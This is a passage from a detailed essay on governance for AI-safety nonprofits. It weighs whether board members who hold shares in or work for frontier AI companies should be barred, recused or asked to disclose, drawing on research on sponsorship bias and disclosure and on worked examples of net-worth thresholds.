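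Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had too little data to say much about harms.

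The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the usual measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader checking the methods would probably have missed whatever caused the difference. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of the other studies did.

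Part of the gap may have an innocent cause, since companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. Part may come from the sponsor's control, since a contract can let the sponsor hold back a bad result even if the researcher is unbiased. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, note that publication agreements often restrict the independence of academic authors.

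A director also has fewer ways to affect a finding than a sponsor does. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways a sponsor can do so: the framing of questions, the design and conduct of the study, the data analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. Ruth doesn't design tests or analyse data, but her board can decide which questions get funded, and it may decide whether a disputed assessment is published and how it is worded. The Cochrane review makes it more plausible that an interested party could bias those decisions in ways that ordinary checks would miss, but it doesn't measure the effect of one director with shares.

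*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a later study, examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with at least one author employed in industry, and in 78.8% of those without. There was a nearly identical gap between trials paid for entirely by industry (92.1%) and trials with mixed funding (about 80%). The trials with industry authors and the trials paid for entirely by industry probably overlap a lot, so the study can't separate the effect of an author's job from the effect of the sponsor's money, and it is weak evidence against having Tom on the board.

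### Why recusal could be constant

Recusal works well when conflicts are rare. A hospital director who owns a building firm can leave the room when the board discusses a new wing. At a nonprofit that tests AI models, conflicts would be frequent because the board often discusses the companies that make them. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If a director worked for one of five such companies, and the board's decisions about particular companies were spread evenly among them, the director would have to leave for a fifth of those decisions. A cautious board would ask the director to leave for the rest too, because a damaging finding about a rival could help the director's employer.

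Other decisions affect every AI company. METR has published its views on what developers should tell the public about the risks of their models, and it responded to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. A similar nonprofit's board might discuss whether to call for mandatory testing, which would cost Tom's employer money. The board also sets the budget and hires the chief executive, and one candidate may be much tougher on AI companies than another. If Tom recuses himself from all of these decisions, he has little left to do as a director, but if he recuses himself only from those about his own employer, he still votes on the ones with the widest effects.

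How serious this is depends on what the nonprofit does. A board that oversees a training programme for young researchers might go months without discussing any particular company. Leaving publication entirely to staff, as Partnership on AI's board does with the results of individual projects, removes the most obvious occasion for recusal, though the board still chooses the strategy and the budget.

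### What outsiders can check

Someone reading an assessment can find out that a director works for an AI company, but not whether the job changed the director's vote. Even specialists struggle to detect bias in published trials. Lisa Bero, senior author of the Cochrane review, said that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" (University of Sydney, 2017). A journalist has far less information about a private board meeting than specialists have about a published trial.

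Under case-by-case judgment, a director's own colleagues usually decide whether a conflict matters. They may like the director, need the director's expertise, or have similar ties themselves. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when they judged conflict-of-interest rules for their own professions. A fixed rule leaves less room for such bias at each appointment, although the same people could still write a lenient rule.

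Brundage and colleagues argue that independence gives auditors their credibility. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and have other team members disclose theirs, because so many experts own shares that a total ban could leave too few auditors. A director is arguably closer to a lead auditor than to a junior team member, since directors and lead auditors are both responsible for the final result.

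Outsiders can check a ban on employees more easily than a ban on large shareholders. People's employers are often public, so a reporter could notice an AI company's employee on the board. Holdings in a private company usually aren't public, so outsiders would have to trust that a board member declared them honestly and that the nonprofit looked into it.

Even a strict rule may not satisfy a determined critic. In September 2026, a post alleging indirect financial ties between Anthropic and METR drew nearly 5 million views. It based this claim on a philanthropist's Anthropic shares and the foundations he funds. Protos reported on the post but had not checked whether its claims were true. METR already refused money from AI companies and donations from their employees, but this did not prevent the accusation. Barring shareholders from the board would not have prevented it either, because the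 alleged tie was through donors. A plain rule may do more to reassure regulators and journalists who read it.

### Staff equity and the OpenAI board in 2023

Some people cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 as proof that people with a financial stake in a company can defeat its board's oversight. The board said it had dismissed Sam Altman because he was "not consistently candid", as Caputo recounts. The dismissal seemed likely to wreck the company's valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for Altman's return, and five days later he was chief executive again, according to TIME.

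The staff had a clear financial reason to want Altman back, but they may also have had others. Some probably admired him, or thought that the board, which gave only a brief public explanation, had treated him unfairly. Others may have feared for their jobs, or believed that AI would be developed more safely if OpenAI did not break up. It is also hard to stay neutral when most of your colleagues have taken a side. All of these motives lead to the same behaviour. It would help to separate them if we knew whether employees with little equity supported Altman less than those with a lot, but neither TIME nor Caputo makes that comparison.

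Whatever the staff's motives, the pressure came from outside the boardroom. The directors had already voted to dismiss Altman, a decision that threatened the company's value. A rule barring shareholders from the board could not have stopped them from pressuring it. Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, drew a different lesson, later arguing that companies' self-regulation would prove unenforceable "under the pressure of immense profit incentives" and that governments had to play an active role.

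The episode is also weaker evidence about safety nonprofits than about companies. OpenAI's board governed people whose wealth depended on its decision, but the staff of a nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models would not normally lose money if their board published a critical assessment.

### From one biased director to a board's decision

Even if Ruth's shares bias her, the board might still make the same decision it would have made otherwise. The experiments measured individual judgments, and Ruth has one of five votes.

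Suppose that each of the five directors, without any conflict, would be equally likely to vote for or against publishing, and that they decide independently. Ruth's vote then decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. If her shares made her 8 percentage points less likely to vote for publishing, the same size as the gap between the two groups of auditors, the board's chance of publishing would fall from 50% to 47%. If three directors had the same conflict, it would fall to about 41%, and if all five did, to about 35%.

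One conflicted director has even less effect when the case for publishing is strong. If each of the other four directors had an 80% chance of voting to publish, they would split evenly only about 15% of the time, and Ruth's bias would lower the chance of publication by about 1 percentage point. On these numbers, a nonprofit could avoid most of the danger by allowing no more than one conflicted director at a time.

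But the calculation leaves out discussion among directors. Ruth knows more about the company than anyone else on the board. If she says that the staff's test was unrealistic, the others may defer to her, and her bias could then affect all five votes. Or they may remember her shares and question her more closely than they would anyone else. We can't tell from the experiments which is more likely, because each participant answered alone.

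Ruth could also affect the result before the board meets. A chief executive who expects her to object may soften the assessment in advance, leaving no dispute for the board to consider. Recusal wouldn't prevent this unless it also kept her away from the chief executive while the staff were writing it. Barring her from the board would remove the chief executive's reason to please her as a director.

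## The case for disclosure and recusal instead

A nonprofit could let Ruth and Tom onto its board and restrict what they do there. They would stay out of decisions about the company that employs Tom and accounts for 40% of Ruth's wealth. They would declare their interest whenever the board discussed AI companies in general, and vote as usual on everything else. Even if their conflicts are harmful, this arrangement is justified as long as managing those conflicts hurts the board less than losing the two directors would.

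Much of a board's work concerns the nonprofit itself, including its accounts, the chief executive's pay, a lease, and whether to hire a fundraiser. Suppose the board takes 40 decisions a year, of which four concern the company and six concern AI companies generally. Ruth and Tom would recuse themselves from the four, disclose their interest before voting on the six, and take part as usual in the other 30. With a bar, the board would lose their votes and advice on all 40. Disclosure and recusal work least well for the six decisions about AI companies generally, because those still affect the company. Requiring recusal from more of them would bring the rule closer to a bar.

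Two directors out of five can't win a vote alone, but they can make it much harder for the other three to win one. Suppose each of the other three has an 80% chance of favouring publication and, in the worst case, Ruth and Tom always vote against it. The board then publishes only if the other three all agree, which happens 51% of the time. Five unconflicted directors with the same views would publish 94% of the time. If Ruth and Tom recuse themselves, the other three decide by majority and publish 90% of the time. The claim that colleagues can outvote a conflicted minority is therefore weak when the minority is two out of five, but recusal restores most of the lost chance of publication.

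### Biases that a rule on shares misses

Suppose another candidate, Priya, has never worked for an AI company and owns no AI shares, but has spent five years publicly calling this company reckless. She has a personal stake in the assessment, because a damaging one would vindicate her and a favourable one would embarrass her. A strict eligibility rule admits Priya and excludes Ruth, even if Ruth has often criticised her old employer and has suffered somewhat for it.

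A disclosure rule can cover both Ruth and Priya. *Request for Feedback* sets out a draft conflict policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking committee in the effective altruism movement. It lists reasons a member might disclose a tie to an applicant, including a history of conflict with the person, opposing political goals, a major favour received, and work on a competing project. The draft leaves these to each member's judgement because they are hard to define. Priya's grudge can't be measured in money as Ruth's shares can, and Priya may not think of it as a grudge.

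Priya's bias is no reason to ignore Ruth's, however. A board could bar large shareholders and still require everyone else to disclose strong commitments.

### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the funder now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He wrote that money might distort his views, since he might come to rely on the salary, and equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt Anthropic commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he acknowledged that some risk would remain. He already held public stocks that tend to move with the AI industry. He also worried that the company could become an echo chamber and that social pressure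 could affect what he said in public.

In the comments, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The reader thought that anyone evaluating Claude's constitution (the document that sets out how the model should behave) should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by finding that further training was unsafe. In reply, he agreed that the conflict was real, that it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence, and that refusing equity would do much to remove it. But he would not turn down so much money lightly. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about security, helping his family and being free to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider once he knew the job better.

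He was also unsure what the general norm should be. If safety staff gave up their equity without getting extra cash in return, they would earn much less than colleagues who work on making models more capable. Some researchers who care about both safety and money would then choose the better-paid work.

Another Anthropic employee went further and claimed that equity made very little difference to their decisions. This person had argued internally for things that would cost the company money and couldn't recall ever considering their own shares while doing so. They thought that friends, colleagues and a stable, high-status job had far more influence, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as much. One commenter answered that people don't notice everything that affects their choices. Another argued that if social pressure is the bigger problem, people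 should refuse the equity and also plan for the social pressure.

In the experiments on agents and their clients, the pay scheme made no significant difference, as the employee would expect. But the agents badly underestimated their own bias, so the employee's memory of not thinking about money is weak evidence.

These arguments concern people who work for an AI company, and only some of them apply to a nonprofit's board. An employee like Tom gets a salary, friends and status from the company, so equity may add little to the bias he already has. Ruth has left, and her shares may now be her strongest tie to the company, so that argument is much weaker in her case. If salary, friends and status do create that much bias, that is another reason to bar Tom before Ruth. The argument about pay doesn't apply at all, because no nonprofit needs to pay its directors in AI shares.

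One remark in the exchange does favour Ruth. A commenter suggested that employees who call for caution may persuade colleagues better by pointing out that everyone in the room, themselves included, will lose money. If Ruth urged the board to publish, her colleagues would know she was arguing against her own interest. But the commenter thought this worked badly with the public, who struggle to tell what is really in a company's interest, and preferred public advocates to have no such ties. A safety nonprofit has to persuade the public as well as its directors.

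### Pledging the shares to charity

Ruth might promise to give her shares away instead of selling them. The best-known case is that of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and co-founder of Anthropic and used to work at OpenAI. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict because she had helped to launch Anthropic. He later disclosed that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He also said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it.

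In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff for a think tank. In his announcement, he cited his marriage as one reason to end any confusion about his role in grants, but he stayed on the funder's board. Adam Scholl, a commenter, replied that the conflict seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy, since he might be among those who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. Scholl asked whether Karnofsky was trying to convert the equity into cash.

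Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, wrote that his wife, Anthropic's president, didn't plan at the time to sell all of her shares in the company. The decision was hers, and the shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating them could affect who governed Anthropic. He also doubted that selling would help much, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, with or without equity. Nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, he wrote, if it had any effect, and people would have to judge his arguments with the conflict in mind. He has since joined Anthropic and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

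A partial pledge can leave a great deal of personal money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven Anthropic co-founders, each worth about $3.7 billion by Forbes's estimate, were pledging 80% of their wealth. On that estimate, each would keep about $740 million.

For Ruth the sums are smaller. If she pledged 80% of her $1.2 million holding, a 5% fall in the share price would cost her $12,000 instead of $60,000, and her chosen charity would lose the other $48,000. If she pledged everything, she would lose nothing and the charity would lose $60,000. If the charity distributes malaria nets, Ruth may care about those nets more than she would have cared about a bigger house, and she could feel quite justified in protecting the share price to fund them. Someone who would be ashamed to vote for her own profit might not notice the same incentive when the money is for others.

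Employers can increase this interest by matching pledges. The Anthropic employee who played down equity had made a legally binding pledge to give away half of it, and said the company matched pledges three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half their equity. If Ruth had such a deal, and the company matched in shares, pledging $600,000 would commit $2.4 million of stock to charity. A 5% fall would then cost her $30,000 and the charity $120,000.

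The pledge also takes effect only when the shares change hands. Until then, a donor can back out of a non-binding pledge, and even a binding one leaves the size of the gift tied to the company's fortunes. Giving the shares to a charity that sells them at once ends that tie. This amounts to divestment, and Ruth could do it before taking her seat if the company allowed the transfer. But the employee pointed out that colleagues with similar charitable priorities hold vastly more equity, so giving up one's own shares barely changes how much good depends on the company's success. Ruth could own no shares and still hope the company does well, because her former colleagues will fund the causes she cares about.

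### Giving up the seat, or only the vote

Some board members with a conflict of interest resign rather than manage it. In 2024, Anthropic announced that Luke Muehlhauser was stepping down from its board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, where he led grantmaking on AI governance. He said the seat conflicted with that work and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

One commentator denied that this was a conflict. He thought a director of Anthropic should be able to argue for strong AI regulation, and that if Anthropic disagreed, something was very wrong with the company. He also suspected that Muehlhauser had kept the less important of his two jobs. A reader agreed, reasoning that Open Philanthropy could easily have found someone with similar beliefs to do the policy work. Another reader noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to take control of the board seat within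 months anyway, which makes the loss of the seat seem less important.

The denial goes too far, because a director owes the company loyalty, and a regulation can be good for the world while costing the company money. If Open Philanthropy had wanted to fund advocates of such a regulation, Muehlhauser would have had conflicting duties. Recusal would have been awkward too, since decisions like that were a large part of his main job. But the critics were right that leaving has a downside. If the most safety-minded person on a board resigns over a manageable conflict, the remaining directors may be worse for safety, even if each of them has fewer conflicts of interest.

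Ruth could also be a board observer, which Coefficient Giving encourages its staff to consider. She could explain how the company trains its safeguards and then leave before the directors argued about publication. The role suits Tom less well, because an observer doesn't have a director's legal duty to protect the nonprofit's secrets, so he would need a separate confidentiality agreement.

If Ruth's influence comes mostly from what she knows, taking away her vote removes only the smaller part of it, and the board then relies on its other members to discount her advice by the right amount.

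### Experiments on disclosure

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued that people don't discount biased advice enough, even after an honest warning, and that the warning can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the main experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, were either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

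Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of the estimators they advised saw this disclosed in large bold type just below the advice.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
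|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much with disclosure as without it. Their suggestions rose by $4, but estimators departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more. Estimators' errors grew and they earned less, though the drop in pay narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt free to mislead someone who had been warned, or may have inflated their numbers to make up for the discount they expected.

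The coin jars were an imperfect test because people tended to undervalue them. Inflated advice therefore sometimes pushed guesses towards the truth, and the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. A second study, with 261 participants, used the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

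Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment on social pressure. Participants chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other, and some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of participants followed the advice if the adviser hadn't revealed this interest, compared with 81% if the adviser had. Participants trusted the advice less after disclosure but found it harder to refuse, because refusing would have denied the adviser a reward or implied that the adviser was corrupt. They resisted better when they could decide in private or had time to think.

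Ruth's colleagues could face the same pressure. Once she has told them about her shares, rejecting her criticism of the staff's test might feel like an accusation. A board could reduce that pressure by having the chair announce the conflict, hearing Ruth's evidence, and discussing it only after she has left. It could also get a second opinion from someone with no stake. In another experiment, participants gave conflicted advice less weight when they also heard from an unconflicted adviser. But this seemed to work only if they heard both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and the bias was obvious.

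#### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had advisers tell a partner how many dots in a large grid were filled in. In the first experiment, all 97 advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more if their partner guessed too high. They overstated the number by 29 dots on average when the conflict was secret and by 92 when they had to disclose it.

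In the second experiment, 101 new advisers could choose to earn money for their partner's accuracy instead. The share who kept the conflict was 63% when nobody would learn of their choice and 33% when they had to disclose it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who guessed within ten dots of the right number rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons.

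A nonprofit could use this effect before appointing anyone by announcing that it will publish its directors' holdings. Some candidates would probably sell first. Ruth might sell if her old employer allowed it. If it didn't, she would be like the advisers in the first experiment, who couldn't avoid their conflict and gave worse advice after disclosing it. Tom could avoid his conflict only by quitting his job.

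Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation or when the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Participants could tell that an adviser had lied if the number he gave was outside the possible range. A biased doctor, however, usually believes the advice and can defend it. A director who doubts a test of an AI model is in much the same position. Her colleagues may never find out whether she was biased or just wrong, so they can't easily learn how far to discount what she says.

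Experts may use a disclosure differently from students guessing at coins. In *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 99% of the reviewers surveyed said they read authors' financial disclosures. Most said they would read a paper more carefully if its lead author owned stock in the company that made the drug, but wouldn't change their recommendation unless they found a flaw in the design or statistics. It would be sensible for the other directors to treat Ruth's objections the same way, provided they know enough to find a flaw. The survey relied on what reviewers said they would do and didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

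These results count against relying on disclosure alone, but they don't show that a bar works better, because none of the experiments tested one. Graham et al. (2025), writing about medical research, call for more evaluation of remedies other than disclosure.

### Lost knowledge and lost quorums

Recusal avoids many of these problems, but it can exclude the person who understands the decision best. The member who drafted the Long-Term Future Fund's policy wanted few recusals for this reason. On most grants, only one or two members knew enough to judge the project, and they were also the most likely to have ties to the applicant. The members worked part-time and could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant, so if the informed member stepped out, the others would have to reject the grant or take that person's word for it. If they took that person's word, their votes would look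 independent on the record but would mainly reflect their trust in the recused member. The drafter preferred to publish the conflict, seek more outside references and let the member vote.

Several commenters objected that a recused member could still supply information and that other members could research the application themselves. One added that the policy achieves nothing if people with large conflicts still make the decision. A board considering one disputed assessment can also spend more than an hour on it or pay an outside expert to review the test.

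Recusals may also leave a small board without a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part for a vote to count. Suppose the nonprofit's bylaws set the quorum at three of the five directors and don't count anyone who is recused. If Ruth and Tom both recuse themselves from the publication decision, three directors remain, and the board loses its quorum if any of them is absent. The table assumes that each remaining director attends 90% of the time, independently of the others.

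| Directors recused | Directors left | Absences the board can afford | Chance of no quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | No quorum possible | 100% |

When all three attend, two votes are enough to decide, unless the bylaws require a majority of all five seats. In that case all three must agree, and one hesitant director can block publication. The company benefits from any deadlock, because an assessment that needs the board's approval stays unpublished in the meantime.

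The nonprofit's bylaws could count recused directors towards the quorum, if state law allows it. The nonprofit could also expand the board to seven seats. With a quorum of four and two recusals, the chance of having no quorum would fall to about 8%. If Ruth and Tom were observers instead, the other three could form the whole board with a quorum of two, and the chance would be about 3%.

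## How a net-worth threshold is set

Ruth's $1.2 million in shares would count as large under almost any rule, but many holdings are harder to classify. A nonprofit that wants to bar large shareholders can define "large" as a sum of money, a percentage of the company, or a percentage of the owner's net worth (a net-worth threshold). No safety nonprofit described above publishes a net-worth threshold, so the 10% limit in this section is only an illustration.

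### Money, ownership and wealth

Let E be the value of a person's equity in frontier AI companies, and N their net worth, which is everything they own, including that equity, minus their debts. The fraction of their net worth in these companies is s = E/N. If the equity loses a fraction d of its value, their net worth falls by the fraction s × d. For Ruth, s = 40%, so a 5% fall in the share price reduces her net worth by 2%.

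The table compares three people whose shares halve in value, and shows whom each kind of limit would keep off a board.

| Shares and net worth | s | Loss if shares halve | Fall in wealth | $15,000 limit | 1% of the company | 10% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of $1 million | 5% | $25,000 | 2.5% | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| $2 million of $40 million | 5% | $1 million | 2.5% | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
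| $20 million of $40 million | 50% | $10 million | 25% | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

The $15,000 figure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, where it helps decide whether a US federal employee may work on a particular matter, not whether they may have the job. As a limit on board seats, it would be easy to apply because nobody would have to reveal their total wealth. But it would exclude all three people, including two who would lose only 2.5% of their wealth if their shares halved in value.

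A limit of 1% of the company would exclude almost nobody. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each when it listed on Nasdaq in November (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options, unvested shares and shares reserved for future grants, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). One percent was therefore worth $11 billion to $15 billion, and the $20 million holding was less than 0.002% of the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10%, an average of about 1.4% each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

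Limits on the percentage of a company that someone may own make more sense for small firms. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, counts a stake of more than 5% in an outside organisation as a "material interest" in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025). Its staff need approval to have such an interest in a Brookings supplier, for example. Five percent of a consultancy worth $400,000 is $20,000, but 5% of Anthropic at its listing was at least $55 billion. An average Anthropic co-founder would fall below the 5% limit, although Brookings separately counts being an officer or employee of the outside organisation as a material interest. A percentage stake shows how much power the owner may have over the company, but a safety nonprofit is more worried about how much the company's fortunes matter to the owner.

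The net-worth threshold addresses that worry, but it is based on the assumption that people care about losses in proportion to their wealth. It treats the person with $50,000 in shares the same as the person with $2 million. A journalist might treat them differently, because a director's $2 million in AI shares is newsworthy whatever else the director owns. A nonprofit that cares about appearances could also bar anyone with more than $1 million in shares, however rich they are.

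The ratio also works badly for people with debts. An engineer with $20,000 in shares, $10,000 in savings and $25,000 in student loans has a net worth of $5,000, so s is 400%, and a 10% limit would bar her over a fairly small holding. If her loans were $30,000, her net worth would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Exempting holdings below a fixed sum, such as $25,000, would solve both problems.

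### Choosing the percentage

A board could derive its threshold from the largest loss it is willing to let a director face. Let L be that loss as a percentage of the director's wealth, and let d be the largest percentage fall in the share price that the board's decisions could cause. The threshold is then L/d.

Suppose the board will tolerate a loss of 1% of a director's wealth. If it thinks a critical assessment could lower the share price by 5%, the threshold is 20% of net worth. If the nonprofit also campaigns for a law that could halve the value of AI companies, the threshold is 2%. If an assessment could lower the price by only 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000%, so a director without debts could have all their wealth in the company and still pass.

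The right percentage therefore depends heavily on what the nonprofit does and on a guess about share prices that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. L is also a guess, because the experiments on auditors and advisers didn't identify a fraction of a person's wealth at which bias begins. A board that picks 10% is choosing from a range of defensible numbers. It can still justify having a threshold, but it should be wary of treating 9% as safe and 11% as corrupting.

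### How a holding drifts past the limit

A director can break a net-worth rule without buying anything if the share price rises. Suppose shares make up a fraction s of the director's wealth. If their price rises to k times its old level and the rest of the director's wealth stays the same, the new fraction is ks/(1 − s + ks). Someone with $80,000 in shares and $920,000 in other assets starts at 8%. If the shares rise fivefold to $400,000, total wealth becomes $1.32 million and the fraction becomes about 30%.

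Anthropic's shares rose that much in about a year. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports that investors paid the equivalent of $14.10 a share in September 2025, and that the company's board valued the shares at about $71.43 at the end of September 2026. The table uses the article's figures, adjusted for a share split, to show how a holding worth 8% of someone's wealth at each earlier date would have changed by the listing.

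| When the holding was 8% of wealth | Price per share | Multiple by the listing at $83 | Share of wealth at the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | 14.8 | 56% |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | 5.9 | 34% |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | 3.2 | 22% |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | 1.4 | 11% |

A holding of listed shares can also cross a limit and come back within hours. A holding worth 8% of someone's wealth at $83 a share would reach a 10% limit at about $106. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (The Korea Times) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The owner would have been over the limit in the morning, at 10.5%, and under it by the close, at 9.2%. By 1 December the company was trading at about $1.4 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion at its listing (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*,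 2026), which would put the same holding at roughly 7.5%.

OpenAI's value moves in jumps because the company is still private. It raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value* (2026). If the price per share rose by the same 47%, a holding worth 8% of someone's wealth in March would have become about 11%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because selling new shares can raise a company's total value without raising the price of each share as much. A director with that holding who relied on the latest funding round would have seen no change for months and then crossed the limit all at once. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame, after which its price will move daily.

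The federal rules give an example of a holding that rises above the threshold. An employee monitoring a company's contract owns less than $15,000 of its shares, which then rise in value to $17,500. Once the employee knows this, they must stop working on matters affecting the company, get a waiver, or sell the excess. The Code of Federal Regulations suggests a standing order telling a broker to sell whenever the holding passes $15,000. Someone who bought 180 Anthropic shares at the listing price would have paid $14,940 and owned about $17,500 worth by that evening.

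A nonprofit's board can't sensibly replace directors at that speed. It could use two limits, admitting people below 10% but requiring them to leave or sell only if they stay above 15% for, say, three months. Directors could recuse themselves in the meantime. But those with similar holdings would tend to cross the limit together, so a sharp rise in one company's shares could force several to recuse themselves from the same decision.

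### What counts as a holding

The ratio looks exact, but a director can often change it by several times through choices about what to include.

#### Unvested shares and options

Suppose a candidate has $500,000 in ordinary savings, $40,000 in vested shares and $600,000 in shares that will vest if she stays at the company. Her shares make up 7.4% of her net worth if only vested shares count, and 56% if unvested shares are included in both E and N. The unvested shares may never become hers, but she would lose if their price fell, and they give her a reason to stay on good terms with her employer. Unvested shares matter most for current employees, since people who leave normally forfeit them. A nonprofit that already bars employees would face this problem mainly with people who kept vesting rights after leaving, or who have accepted a job but not yet started.

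MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines equity to include stock options and other "existing or contingent ownership interests".

Options need a further adjustment because their owner must pay a fixed price, called the strike price, to buy each share. An option used today is worth the market price minus the strike. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's employees had 1.77 billion options at an average strike of $2.91 when the company listed. At a market price of $83, each was worth about $80, and its value moved almost exactly with the share price.

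An option with a higher strike is more sensitive to the share price. Suppose a director has 10,000 options with a strike of $58.90. At a share price of $83 they are worth $241,000, and if she has $2.2 million in other assets, they are 9.9% of her wealth. A 10% fall in the share price would cut their value by about 34%. For small price changes, she gains and loses as much as someone with 10,000 shares, worth $830,000. That amount is 34% of her wealth, which is a better measure of what she has at stake than 9.9%. A rule should therefore count the full value of the shares an option covers, at least when the share price is above the strike.

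#### Shares the owner can't sell

Before a company lists, its shares can have several prices at once. Besides the board's figure of $71.43, Protos reported a price of $85.10 on Nasdaq Private Market in early October and a private data provider's estimate of about $90.80 later that month. The last funding round, in May, was at $58.90. A director with 10,000 shares and $6.5 million in other assets would have had 8.3% of her wealth in Anthropic at the May price, 9.9% at the board's price, and 11.6% or 12.3% at the other two. She would have complied with a 10% limit only if the nonprofit used the May price or the board's.

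The board's figure discounted the shares because owners couldn't readily sell them. Accountants have good reason to apply such a discount, but in a conflict rule it makes shareholders look less conflicted just because their shares are hard to sell. It would be safer to use the most recent price outside investors paid, without the discount.

Even after a listing, selling takes time. Anthropic let employees sell 10% of their shares on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must commit to a sale in advance, often 60 days ahead. Former employees must also sell in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. If Ruth's old employer listed on the terms Anthropic gave its employees, and the share price stayed level, she could reduce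 her stake from 40% of her wealth to 36% on the first day and 22% after the results. To reach 10%, she would need to sell three-quarters of her shares, which would take until months after the listing. A nonprofit could appoint her once her sales plan was binding and have her recuse herself until the planned sales were complete.

#### Pledged shares

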